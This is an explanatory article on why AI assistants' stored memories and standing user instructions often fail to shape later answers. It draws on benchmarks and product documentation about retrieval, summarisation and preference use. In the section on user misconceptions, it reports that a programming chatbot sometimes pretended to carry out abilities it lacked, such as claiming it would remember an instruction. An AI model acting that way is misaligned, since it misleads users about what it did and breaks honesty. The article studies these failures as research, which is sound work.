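# Why standing instructions in an assistant's memory fail to govern its behaviour in later sessions

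## How a standing instruction reaches an assistant's answer

Memory lets AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. People use it to avoid repeating details such as their job or their taste in books, and to set rules such as "ask before deleting files", "stop using em dashes" or "never suggest peanuts". A standing instruction is a rule that a user states once and intends to apply in later sessions until they withdraw it. A session is one conversation or agent run, and it starts without the text of earlier sessions unless the system supplies it. Assistants often break a standing instruction even though they have saved it and can repeat it correctly when the user asks.

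*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), a study of whether assistants act on what they remember about people, describes a user who mentions a peanut allergy only in an email that the assistant is polishing. The memory software extracts the allergy correctly. Weeks later, in a new session, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

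A user can state the same concern as a fact, a preference or a standing instruction, and the assistant has to handle each differently. "I am allergic to peanuts" is a fact. It contains no request, so the assistant has to work out what it means for a recipe. "I like short answers" is a preference, which comes in degrees and gives way when a question needs a long answer. "Never suggest peanuts" is a standing instruction, and more exactly a user constraint, because it limits what the assistant may do. Anyone can check whether an answer follows it by checking whether the suggested dish contains peanuts.

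Even with the explicit instruction, the assistant must later work out when it applies. The instruction's trigger, the situation in which it should change what the assistant does, is a request for a Thai dish that doesn't mention peanuts, so the assistant has to know that pad thai usually contains them. If the system saved only the instruction and not the reason for it, the assistant also can't tell whether the user would mind peanuts in a recipe meant for a friend.

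### Five stages between the instruction and the recipe

The instruction passes through five stages on its way to the later answer. In the table, "memory store" means the saved statements about a user that a system can give the model in a later session.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Software, often a language model, picks the statement out of the conversation and writes it down. | The allergy appears in passing in an email, and the software makes no note of it. |
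| Storage | The statement stays in the memory store for weeks while other entries arrive. | An automatic update turns "never suggest peanuts" into "careful about food". |
| Delivery | The system places the statement in the text that the model reads before it answers. | A search of the store for "Thai dish" returns a trip to Bangkok and misses the peanut entry. |
| Interpretation | The model works out what the statement means for the present request. | The model takes the rule to cover snacks and overlooks a garnish. |
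| Application | The model writes an answer that complies. | The model notes the allergy in its first line and lists crushed peanuts among the toppings. |

The user sees only the plate of pad thai, which looks the same whichever stage failed. The user can find out more with a recall test, by asking the assistant directly, "Do I have any food allergies?" A right answer shows that the system recorded and stored the allergy and can deliver it in response to that question. The system may still have failed to deliver it for the Thai dish, because a request for dinner resembles the stored entry much less than a question about allergies does. Feng and colleagues therefore pair each recall test with a behaviour test, a task in which the stored information matters but the request doesn't mention it.

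### The prompt is the model's only access to the past

The language model inside an assistant does not change as a user talks to it. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, are the same for every user, and it computes each answer from the text it is given. That text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can read while it writes an answer.

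A short formula captures the arrangement. It comes from Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark for the harm that stored memories can do to answers. They write the memory store of a user *u* as a set of plain-text statements, *M*ᵤ = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}. In a new session the user types a query *q*, and the system builds the prompt

*p* = [*M*ᵤ ‖ *q*]

where the double bar means that the system joins the two pieces of text end to end. The model then generates its answer *y* from *p* alone: *y* ~ *f*(· | *p*), an answer drawn from the probabilities that the model *f* assigns to possible texts given that prompt.

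A standing instruction can reach the model only through the prompt, *p*. If the peanut statement is missing from *p*, the model answers as if the user had never made it. Some assistants let the model request a search of old conversations, but the results are also added to the prompt. A company may also train later models on its users' chats, but this changes the model for everybody, so it isn't a way to deliver one person's instruction.

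In the formula, an instruction also looks much like anything else in the store. Pulipaka and colleagues describe the statements in *M*ᵤ as preferences, attributes and past facts, all of which are lines of text, so "Never suggest peanuts" reaches the model in the same form as "is learning the guitar". Unless the designers mark instructions separately, the model can tell that a line is binding only from its wording.

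### Three ways of delivery

The simplest way to get a standing instruction to the model is to include its text in every session. In principle, custom instructions, which users write in a settings field to say how the assistant should respond, work this way. So do rule files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of every session. Pulipaka and colleagues infer from extracted system prompts that chat assistants also usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. Including the text every time removes the risk that a search misses the instruction, but it doesn't ensure that the model applies it correctly. Coding agents break rules they have loaded, and models bring stored details into answers where they don't belong.

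It also works only while the store is small. The test cases in *PersistBench* hold between 4 and 16 memories, ten on average, which is a few lines of text. Google wants Gemini to draw on far more. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Gemini 3 has a context window of a million tokens, and that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it by orders of magnitude. The system then has to select which material to put in the context window.

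The usual method of choosing is retrieval by similarity, the core of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches text from a store at the time of the request and the model answers with its help. Older versions match keywords. Newer ones use embeddings. An embedding model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and training arranges these arrows so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. A common measure of closeness between a query **q** and a stored item **m** is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

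sim(**q**, **m**) = (**q** · **m**) / (|**q**| |**m**|)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. In top-*k* retrieval, the system scores every stored item against the request and passes on only the *k* highest-scoring items.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the store contains "loves Thai food", "is planning a trip to Bangkok", "cooks for two on weeknights" and "never suggest peanuts". For the request "recommend a Thai dish for tonight", the first three may well outrank the fourth, so the rule is never passed to the model. Keyword matching does worse here, because the request and the rule have no word in common. Similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, but a constraint can be relevant to a request it doesn't resemble.

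A third way is to carry the past in a summary. A model reads a long history and writes a shorter text, which the system then supplies to later sessions. This saves space and can keep the peanut line in the model's context whatever the request. But the model has to decide what matters before the trigger arrives, and it can easily drop or soften a single remark about peanuts in a month of conversations about spreadsheets. In a step called compaction, agents similarly replace their history with a summary during a long run so that they can keep working. In one incident, an agent deleted emails after compaction had removed the user's instruction.

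### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

The products mix these methods. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The current version continually updates a broad summary of relevant context. The older version, which OpenAI calls legacy, keeps a list of individual items, and some users can switch back to it. Custom instructions are separate from both, and OpenAI describes them as "direct guidance" on what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond.

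OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of every conversation or search the history for every response, but looks for context when that is likely to improve the answer. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advised users to rely on saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, because chat history loses details. That is sound advice for the peanut rule, though it directs users to the kind of explicit list that the newer summary is meant to improve on. In a post the same month on how it evaluates memory, OpenAI listed following preferences and constraints as a separate aim from carrying context forward. Its example was that ChatGPT, once told that a user is vegetarian, should act consistently with that from then on.

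Claude saves memory as separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* (November 2026). Users can read, edit and delete each topic, or say "remember this" to add one. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the search appears in the conversation as a tool call. A few organisations still have the earlier design, in which Claude refreshes a summary every 24 hours and that summary provides context for every new conversation outside a project.

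For the peanut allergy, the most important factor is that Claude does not store health topics unless the user turns on a setting for sensitive subjects. The first time it declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn the setting on, but nothing from before that point is added to memory. Anthropic's announcement of the feature, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude will remember when suggesting recipes if the setting is on. With the setting off, the allergy is lost at the recording stage, by design, to protect privacy. The announcement does not specify whether "never suggest peanuts", given without the reason, counts as a health topic or a food preference.

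According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, as of late November 2026, Gemini analyses each prompt to determine whether custom instructions, past chats or connected Google apps could help with the answer. Taken literally, this means that Gemini may answer some prompts without using even the custom instructions. Venkatachary explains that the model calls search tools built on embedding retrieval, and a step called context packing condenses the results into the context window. Users can also save statements directly, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. A label under the answer usually shows when Gemini has used saved information, but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

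Google has published the most specific list of failures. One known problem Venkatachary names is "overlooking corrections", as when a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and a week later gets a steakhouse recommendation. He writes that this happens more often when the prompt is ambiguous. Google also tries to keep Gemini from making proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, though Gemini will discuss such data if the user asks. Because of this deliberate precaution, Gemini might discuss an allergy mentioned in an email when the user asks about it but not account for it when suggesting a recipe, just as if it had overlooked the allergy by mistake.

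None of the three companies tells users in these documents not to rely on memory for an allergy. OpenAI warns about lost detail, and Google warns about missed corrections and answers that rely too heavily on personal information. Anthropic says Claude will not save government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks. Anthropic sounds confident that Claude will act on what it does save.

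### What users assume about memory

Users have expected assistants to remember earlier sessions even when the assistants had no such memory. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from a free chatbot that had no user accounts and no memory of earlier chats. In 450 conversations, they found at least one request that presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked. Memory of earlier sessions was one of the eight kinds of ability they looked for, and the figure covers all eight, so it doesn't show how common the mistake about memory was. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that users' beliefs can't be read directly from a log, since some users may only have been trying things out.

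More troubling, the chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations. In others it qualified its answer or pretended to do what the user had asked. Among the frequent misconceptions, refusals were rarest where pretending was easiest, and a language model can easily pretend to remember an instruction by writing "I'll remember that".

The major assistants have since acquired real memory, so the same expectation is now sometimes right, depending on the product and on settings that users may not have in mind. A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories unless the user later saves it, and sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, use no memory when they run on the user's own computer. To find out whether the peanut rule got past the first stage, a user has to open the memory settings and look for it. In ChatGPT the rule may be stored even if it doesn't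 appear there, because the summary shown to users can omit things that the system remembers.

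## Preferences the assistant can recite but does not act on

Feng and colleagues tested how often an assistant can recall something about a user but fails to use it. They gave 16 systems conversations containing 1,000 user preferences, then ran a recall test and a behaviour test on each preference. They use "preference" for anything about a user that ought to affect an answer, including hay fever and homesickness as well as a taste for Japanese food.

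Testing both recall and use of the same preference shows whether a system acts on what it remembers. Either test alone can mislead, because a system can pass a recall test without ever using the information, or suggest an indoor outing to someone with hay fever by luck. Feng and colleagues found only one earlier benchmark with both kinds of test, and it applied them to different preferences. TriggerBench, which tests whether models act at the right moment, also has matched recall questions.

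### How the experiment worked

All the users are fictional. Feng and colleagues took 50 personas from *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a dataset of 1,000 synthetic users and their conversations with chatbots, and chose 20 preferences for each. They then prepared three versions of the conversation in which each preference comes up. For a pollen allergy, the versions run roughly like this:

- **Explicit:** the user tells the chatbot that they get hay fever every spring.
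- **Incidental:** the user wants help polishing an email, which happens to mention sneezing a lot and meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- **Inferential:** the user describes watery eyes on windy days among the blossom and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy, but never mentions an allergy.

They mixed the 20 conversations with about 60 others from the same persona to make a history of around 30,000 tokens. Each system processed this history and then took the two tests in separate sessions. In the recall test, they asked a direct question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In the behaviour test, they made an ordinary request, such as for fun weekend activities in spring. GPT-5 judged the answers to both. Without any history, the models got fewer than 3% of the recall questions right, so a correct answer was rarely a guess.

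For the behaviour test, the judge also saw an answer that the same model had written without any memory. The system passed only if its answer took the preference into account in a way that the no-memory answer did not.

Four of the systems were long-context systems, which skip retrieval and put the whole history into the context window of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash or Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The other twelve used retrieval or memory software, and all of them wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini so that differences between them would come from the memory, not the model.

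### The utilisation rate

The main measure is the utilisation rate, the share of recalled preferences that the system also acts on:

utilisation rate = *N*(recalled and acted on) / [*N*(recalled and acted on) + *N*(recalled, not acted on)]

Suppose a system sees 100 preferences, with these invented results:

| | Passes behaviour test | Fails behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes recall test | 48 | 32 |
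| Fails recall test | 5 | 15 |

The system recalls 80 preferences and acts on 48 of them, so its utilisation rate is 48/80, or 60%. It passes the behaviour test on 53 preferences in total, but the rate leaves out the five it could not recall. A system that recalls few preferences can therefore still have a high rate. If it recalled only ten and acted on nine, it would score 90%.

### Recall was nearly perfect and use was not

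The table gives results for the four long-context systems and for Mem0, the most successful memory software in the study. The explicit utilisation rates for GPT-4o-mini, Claude and Mem0 come from adding up the study's more detailed counts.

| System | Recall of explicit preferences | Utilisation rate, explicit | Utilisation rate, average of all three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole history | 84% | 20% | 16% |
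| GPT-4o, whole history | 99% | 38% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, whole history | 99.5% | 72% | 57% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, whole history | 99% | 82% | 65% |
| Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 72% | 55% |

In the study, even the best system acts on no more than about two-thirds of what it recalls. That figure averages the three versions, and in two of them the system has to infer a preference that the user never states. Standing instructions are normally explicit, so Claude's 82% on the version with stated preferences is more relevant. Even there, Claude failed the behaviour test on nearly one in five of the preferences it could recall. The comparison with instructions is loose, though, because the examples that Feng and colleagues print are tastes, health conditions and feelings. A user who says "I'm really into kaiseki" hasn't told the assistant to do anything.

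Mem0 extracts short factual statements from each conversation and later retrieves the ones that seem relevant. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average utilisation rate from 16.3% to 54.6% without changing the model. Feng and colleagues conclude that good memory software helps by putting information into a form the model can act on. The shorter prompt may also have helped, since the model no longer had to read 30,000 tokens of conversation. Zep, which builds a graph of facts and events over time, made little difference to the utilisation rate. With Zep, GPT-4o-mini averaged 16.7% and recalled only 53% of explicit preferences.

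Average utilisation across the systems was lowest for health preferences and second lowest for emotional ones, such as guilt about time away from one's children. Feng and colleagues call this a safety concern and suggest that these preferences take more reasoning to apply than a favourite cuisine does. With Mem0, the rates were 45% for health and 38% for emotional preferences, compared with 55% to 64% for the other types. But Claude's rates were highest for these two types, at about 71% each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for 13 of the 16 systems, so the averages mostly reflect the weakness of one small model from 2024.

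Claude had a different problem with health conditions. When a user revealed one only incidentally, Claude could recall it in just 22% of cases, even though the whole conversation was in its context window. Some of these conversations contain very few clues. In one, shortened for print, a person could also easily miss the user's pollen allergy, because the only sign of it is that the user stays indoors and takes a pipe outside only in the cooler evening hours.

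### Why a recalled preference went unused

Feng and colleagues then looked for the cause in 722 cases where Mem0 had passed the recall test but failed the behaviour test. They first repeated the behaviour test with the original conversation about the preference in the prompt. If GPT-4o-mini now passed, they attributed the original failure to retrieval, because the model could use the conversation once it had it. If it failed, they tried again with only the preference itself, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If it then passed, they called this a comprehension failure, because the model had failed to extract the preference from the conversation. If it still failed, they called this an application failure.

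| Cause of failure | Explicit (273 cases) | Incidental (168 cases) | Inferential (281 cases) | All 722 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 48.7% | 11.3% | 24.9% | 30.7% |
| Comprehension | 34.8% | 69.6% | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| Application | 16.5% | 19.0% | 14.2% | 16.2% |

Comprehension failures make up more than half of the total, mainly because most of the cases involve preferences that the user only hinted at. When the user had stated the preference outright, retrieval failures were the most common. Mem0 recalled 977 of the 1,000 explicit preferences but failed to act on 273 of them, with about 133 retrieval failures, 95 comprehension failures and 45 application failures. The application failures, in which the model had the plain statement in its prompt, were fewer than 5% of the explicit preferences that Mem0 could recall.

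Mem0 runs a new search for each request, so it could miss a preference that it had just recalled correctly. A question about weekend activities has little in common with a statement about pollen, so the search can miss that statement, just as a search for a Thai dish can miss the peanut rule. A user who asks about an allergy directly is testing the kind of request for which retrieval is easiest.

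"It remembered and ignored me" can therefore describe several faults. If the search missed the rule, a better model won't help. If the model had the right conversation but couldn't extract the rule, storing the rule as a plain sentence might be enough. Researchers also classify these faults differently. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), which finds retrieval to be the main fault, counts a utilisation failure whenever the system retrieved at least one relevant memory and the model still answered wrongly. That definition combines comprehension and application failures.

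The percentages also make the three-way split look more exact than it is. Feng and colleagues inferred a retrieval failure when supplying the conversation fixed the answer. But Mem0 might have retrieved the right fact among several others, and the full conversation might only have made it harder to overlook. "Comprehension" is an awkward label for the explicit cases, because the user states the preference and the model has little to work out. A single bare sentence may have been more prominent than a chat.

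*We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of memory in conversations with fictional characters, used a more direct method, checking what the model had received in a sample of failures. In 36 cases the memory was missing from the model's input, and in 64 it was there but the response didn't reflect it. That is a larger share of failures after retrieval than Feng and colleagues found for explicit preferences, but the task is different because a character has to show a memory through what it says and does in a scene.

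### The gap without retrieval

Results from the long-context systems confirm that failed retrieval can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o had every conversation in its context window during both tests. It recalled 99% of the explicit preferences but acted on 38% of those.

*JustMem* (2026) reports a similar drop between two existing benchmarks. When the model received the full text of long conversations, it answered 57% of factual questions correctly on LoCoMo. It scored 22% on LoCoMo-Plus, where an earlier remark implies a constraint on a later request that doesn't resemble it. The benchmarks use different questions, so part of the drop may come from LoCoMo-Plus being harder in general. With basic retrieval the drop was larger, from 64% to 16%, as one would expect if similarity search fails to retrieve some of the constraints.

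*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, the forerunner of these experiments. The benchmark contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. In one pair, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Zhao and colleagues chose each request so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. They wrote each preference in one explicit and two implicit forms, which gives 3,000 test items across 20 topics, and inserted unrelated conversations of up to 100,000 tokens between the preference and the request.

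For most of the models, accuracy was below 10% after only ten turns of unrelated conversation, or about 3,000 tokens. All of this text fitted easily in the context window. Zhao and colleagues then added one sentence to the request, reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preference. On restaurant questions, this had a large effect:

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
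|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Gemini's jump from 7% to 91% with a reminder shows that it could find and follow the preference, but usually didn't without one. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, presumably because they could no longer find the preference in so much text. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, still used the preference almost every time when reminded, but rarely otherwise.

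The models in that table are now old, but the reminder also helped GPT-5. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reminder with 100 fictional users whose preferences emerged gradually over several conversations. With a history of 142,000 tokens, it improved GPT-5's answers about as much as retrieval did, but at 247,000 tokens retrieval worked better. Performance also got worse when more unrelated conversation came between the preference and the request, even if the total length stayed the same.

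These results suggest that the figures from Feng and colleagues depend partly on their prompt. The prompt described the model only as a helpful personal assistant and did not instruct it to consult the information it had about the user. A product that adds such an instruction to every request could do better.

### What counts as a failure

The behaviour test in *Know It, Act on It* measures whether memory made a visible difference, which is different from whether the answer respects the preference. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy asks for a breakfast idea, and the model suggests porridge with berries both with and without memory. The answer is safe, but the judge's instructions tell it to fail an answer that handles the preference no differently from the no-memory one.

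This matters most for constraints. Most answers comply with "never suggest peanuts" by accident, and a cautious model that warns everybody about allergens makes its no-memory answer harder to beat. Feng and colleagues tried to limit this by asking for tasks in which knowing the preference would noticeably change the answer, and they inspected 100 of them by hand. Even so, a utilisation rate of 82% doesn't mean that Claude violated the other 18% of the preferences it recalled.

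The test can also be too lenient. An answer passes if its suggestions, tone or direction seem shaped by the preference, so a recipe that opens with sympathy for the user's peanut allergy and then lists crushed peanuts could pass. PrefEval handles this case better because Zhao and colleagues check separately whether an answer acknowledges the preference and whether it violates it. They use the term "inconsistency violation" for an answer that does both. Such violations became more common when the researchers used reminders and other methods to draw the model's attention to the preference.

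Some passes probably have nothing to do with the preference. Zep could recall only 2.3% of the incidental preferences but passed the behaviour test on 10.8% of them. Other information it had stored about the user may explain some of these passes, and chance or a lenient judge may explain the rest.

GPT-5 judged the answers, and it also wrote the test questions and many of the conversations. It was also shown which answer came from the system with memory. When Feng and colleagues hid this on a sample of 200, GPT-5 gave the same verdict 95% of the time, and the verdicts that changed were split equally between the two directions. Its agreement with human annotators was also high, although the main text and the appendix give slightly different figures.

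The judge may not reward what users want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people evaluated answers to their own questions, written with their own memories. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and they liked heavily personalised ones less. Automatic judges favoured the memory-based answers more often than the users did. So when an assistant doesn't act on a user's taste in tea, the user might have preferred that. This is a much weaker excuse for ignoring an allergy or a rule that the user gave explicitly.

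### Results for newer models

Models released later in 2026 use preferences much more readily when the preferences are in the prompt. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gave models including GPT-6 Astra a list of 16 memories, a situation and a request, and told them to use the memories when relevant. A judge scored each answer 0 if it didn't rely on the preference, 0.5 if it relied on it implicitly and 1 if it relied on it openly. Where the preference fitted the situation, six models averaged between 78 and 88 out of 100. Without the memories, they scored between 11 and 16.

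This is not a utilisation rate, so it can't show how much the models have improved since Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The same models scored between 65 and 84 when the situation called for setting the preference aside, so part of their success comes from a tendency to use whatever is on the list. Because Lu and colleagues put the preference in the prompt themselves, their results don't show whether a product's memory would have retrieved it.

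In other recent tests, models were still much better at answering questions about a memory than at acting on it, even when they were given the right one. In *We Are What We Remember*, a model that received the correct memories answered 97% of direct questions about them but reflected them in only 51% of the scenes that called for them. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) tested an agent on tasks that involved using software tools and producing documents. Given the correct memories, the agent answered nearly all direct questions about them but still made errors on the tasks. Its results improved when the researchers also told it which tools to use, in what order, and where to find the information each tool needed. It already had the user's requirements, and part of its difficulty was turning them into the right settings and actions.

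## What studies of retrieval-augmented generation show

Studies of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) mostly attribute failures to the search of the memory store, and much less to how the model uses the results. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao built nine systems by combining three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations between two people, with five stored items provided for each question.

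The simplest systems stored the raw conversation in chunks of three turns. Others had a language model extract separate facts, as Mem0 does, or summarise each session in a paragraph. For retrieval, the systems compared embeddings by cosine similarity, matched keywords with BM25, a standard formula, or ran both searches and had GPT-5.2 pick the best five results.

| Accuracy | Cosine similarity | Keywords (BM25) | Both, then GPT-5.2 picks |
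|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| Average | 73.4% | 57.1% | 77.2% |

Average accuracy varied by 20 points across retrieval methods, from 57.1% to 77.2%. Changing what the system stored had a smaller effect, which Yuan and colleagues put at 3 to 8 points, although their figures show a gap of 13 points under keyword search. Raw chunks, which need no language model to prepare, did best with the other two retrieval methods.

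A language model also sorted the wrong answers by cause. Retrieval failures led to wrong answers on 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the system, while failures to use retrieved text led to wrong answers on 4% to 8%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models use relevant text effectively once they have it, and that designers can gain more from better search than from more elaborate ways of writing memories.

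The figures support a somewhat weaker claim, that failures of use don't shrink as search improves and so make up a larger share of the remaining errors. In the most accurate system, 18.8% of answers were wrong, and failures of use accounted for 6.2 percentage points, or a third of the errors. The judge also undercounted these failures. Human annotators found 39 in a sample of 200 wrong answers, and the judge had classed 16 of those 39 as retrieval failures. The "retrieval" category also includes cases in which the store never held enough detail, which are failures of recording or storage that no search could fix.

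### Questions that point to their own answer

Differences in the questions explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that GPT-4o could recall 99% of stated preferences but acted on only 38% of those. A LoCoMo question asks for something in the conversation, so it usually shares a subject, and often some words, with the passage that answers it. A user who asks for a dinner idea doesn't mention their allergy, so the request has less in common with the passage that records it.

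The similarity values in this table are invented, but they show the effect:

| Stored item | "Which food did I tell you never to suggest?" | "Give me an idea for dinner tonight" |
|---|---|---|
| Never suggest peanuts | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likes dinners that take under half an hour | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Bought a wok in March | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Is trying to eat less meat | 0.39 | 0.48 |

If the system gives the model only the three best matches, the peanut rule ranks first for the question but is left out for the dinner request. Having a stronger model choose from the results wouldn't help, because it can only choose from what the searches found. The question is also easier than the dinner request once the model has the rule, because the model only has to repeat it.

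Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Locomo-Plus*, tested requests like the one for dinner. In their example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to avoid distractions, and much later asks whether to start watching a new TV series. The researchers had a language model write such pairs of remarks and requests, discarded pairs that were too similar in wording or meaning, checked the rest by hand and inserted them into LoCoMo conversations.

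| System | LoCoMo | LoCoMo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole history | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole history | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o, five passages found by the best of three embedding models | 45.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |

As in *JustMem*, retrieval increased the failures but wasn't their main cause, since GPT-4o missed almost four-fifths of the cases even when given the whole history. The test is harder than following a standing instruction such as "Never suggest peanuts", because the user never asks the assistant to discourage television, which leaves it more to infer.

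A benchmark with newer models again suggests that retrieval is the problem. *CUE-Mem* (2026) tests memory for things that users reveal only indirectly, in conversations that include images. With GPT-5.4-mini, memory systems scored an average of 32 points lower on recalling people or objects when the information came from indirect cues instead of explicit statements, and 19 points lower on personalised recommendations. Even the best memory systems scored far below the same models given the relevant evidence directly. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is preserving and finding the evidence, and that answering from it is much less of a problem.

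The two sets of findings mostly describe different situations. Models rarely fail to use a memory they have received when the request names what it needs. If the request doesn't name it, the search often misses the memory, and older models such as GPT-4o often overlook it even when they receive it. Newer models overlook fewer memories, so search failures account for a larger share of their problem. Nobody has measured that share for explicit standing instructions in a commercial assistant.

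### Perfect retrieval still leaves errors

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LongMemEval*, a benchmark of 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. In one experiment, they gave the model only the sessions that contained the answer, so no search was needed. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 82.2% to 92.4%, depending on how they presented the sessions and what they told the model to do with them.

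The model scored lowest when it received the sessions in JSON, a structured data format, and had to answer straight away. It scored highest when it received them in JSON but was told to write down the relevant information from each session first and then reason from these notes. With sessions in ordinary text, taking notes raised accuracy from 86.2% to 91.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the note-taking, and JSON helped only in combination with it.

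Wu and colleagues tested a full system with retrieval and found that models had the right material but still answered wrongly on 15% to 19% of questions. These cases made up 40% to 50% of all errors, a much larger share than in the LoCoMo study. The comparison is rough because the models date from 2024 and many of the questions require facts from several sessions, but it shows that the low rate of 4% to 8% doesn't hold for every model and every kind of question.

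Note-taking is easy to add to an assistant, but it may help less with a standing instruction than with a question. A question such as "How long is my commute?" shows the model what to look for in its notes. When the user makes a dinner request, the model has to identify the peanut rule as relevant before writing it down.

### Summaries that drop the condition

Many standing instructions have conditions, such as "ask before deleting anything in the shared folder" or "no peanuts when my brother is visiting". Memory software that shortens text can keep the topic and lose the condition. The assistant then asks before deleting any file, or leaves out peanuts all year.

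*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems on rules like these. In one case, a character called Thorne starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved memories recorded that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart on the wall, but not the threshold. Asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker, when the correct answer was no.

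In a harder version, the researchers spread each rule over three sentences, as people often do in conversation. All four systems compressed the text so much that they lost or altered important details. Giving the memory software a stronger language model generally didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse because the model wrote longer memories that cluttered the prompt.

Storing every conversation word for word avoids these errors. Garg and colleagues also tried this, and it worked best on the rules with conditions. It did worst on questions that required several scattered facts, because nothing in the store linked them. A designer who keeps the user's exact words therefore still needs a good way to find them.

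Sometimes a vague summary and a poor search together cause an error. Another character, Amara, writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The system retrieved an entry that gave the condition as "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered that she might write one from a coastal resort. Other entries in the store held enough information to recover the hometown condition, so Garg and colleagues count this as a retrieval failure. If the retrieved entry had kept the original wording, the search would not have needed to find any others.

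Wu and colleagues saw a similar loss in a real product when they tested ChatGPT by hand in August 2024. It generally recorded facts as soon as the user stated them, but as the conversations went on, it often altered them while compressing its memory. With GPT-4o, it answered 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 92% when the same model read the complete conversations. OpenAI has since replaced that memory system for many users, so the figures don't describe the current one.

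In *MemFail*, as in the LoCoMo study, models rarely misused a memory that was correct and complete. But these questions also mention the behaviour that the rule governs, so they don't test whether a model would remember the rule when a request doesn't mention that behaviour, such as a request for a weekend plan.

### "Never" and "without" in a similarity search

Prohibitions cause a further problem, because similarity depends much more on a text's subject than on whether it affirms or denies something. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) gives an example from Google Search, which answered a question about what to do after a seizure with a list of actions that University of Utah Health had told readers to avoid, such as holding the person down.

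"NevIR: Negation in Neural Information Retrieval" tests retrievers on pairs of passages that are nearly identical except for a negation. Each passage has its own question, and a retriever passes only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. Random ranking would pass 25% of the time. Most retrievers did worse than that because they ranked the same passage first for both questions.

Newer retrievers do better, but embedding models still have trouble. Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, obtained these results:

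| Method | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 16.2% |
| GritLM-7B, the best embedding model | 39.0% |
| o3-mini, reading and ranking the passages itself | 77.3% |

The LoCoMo study used the first of these embedding models. The model processes each passage before the question arrives, whereas o3-mini reads the question and both passages together. Reading every passage this way takes a lot of computation, so systems generally do it only for a short list found by a less demanding search.

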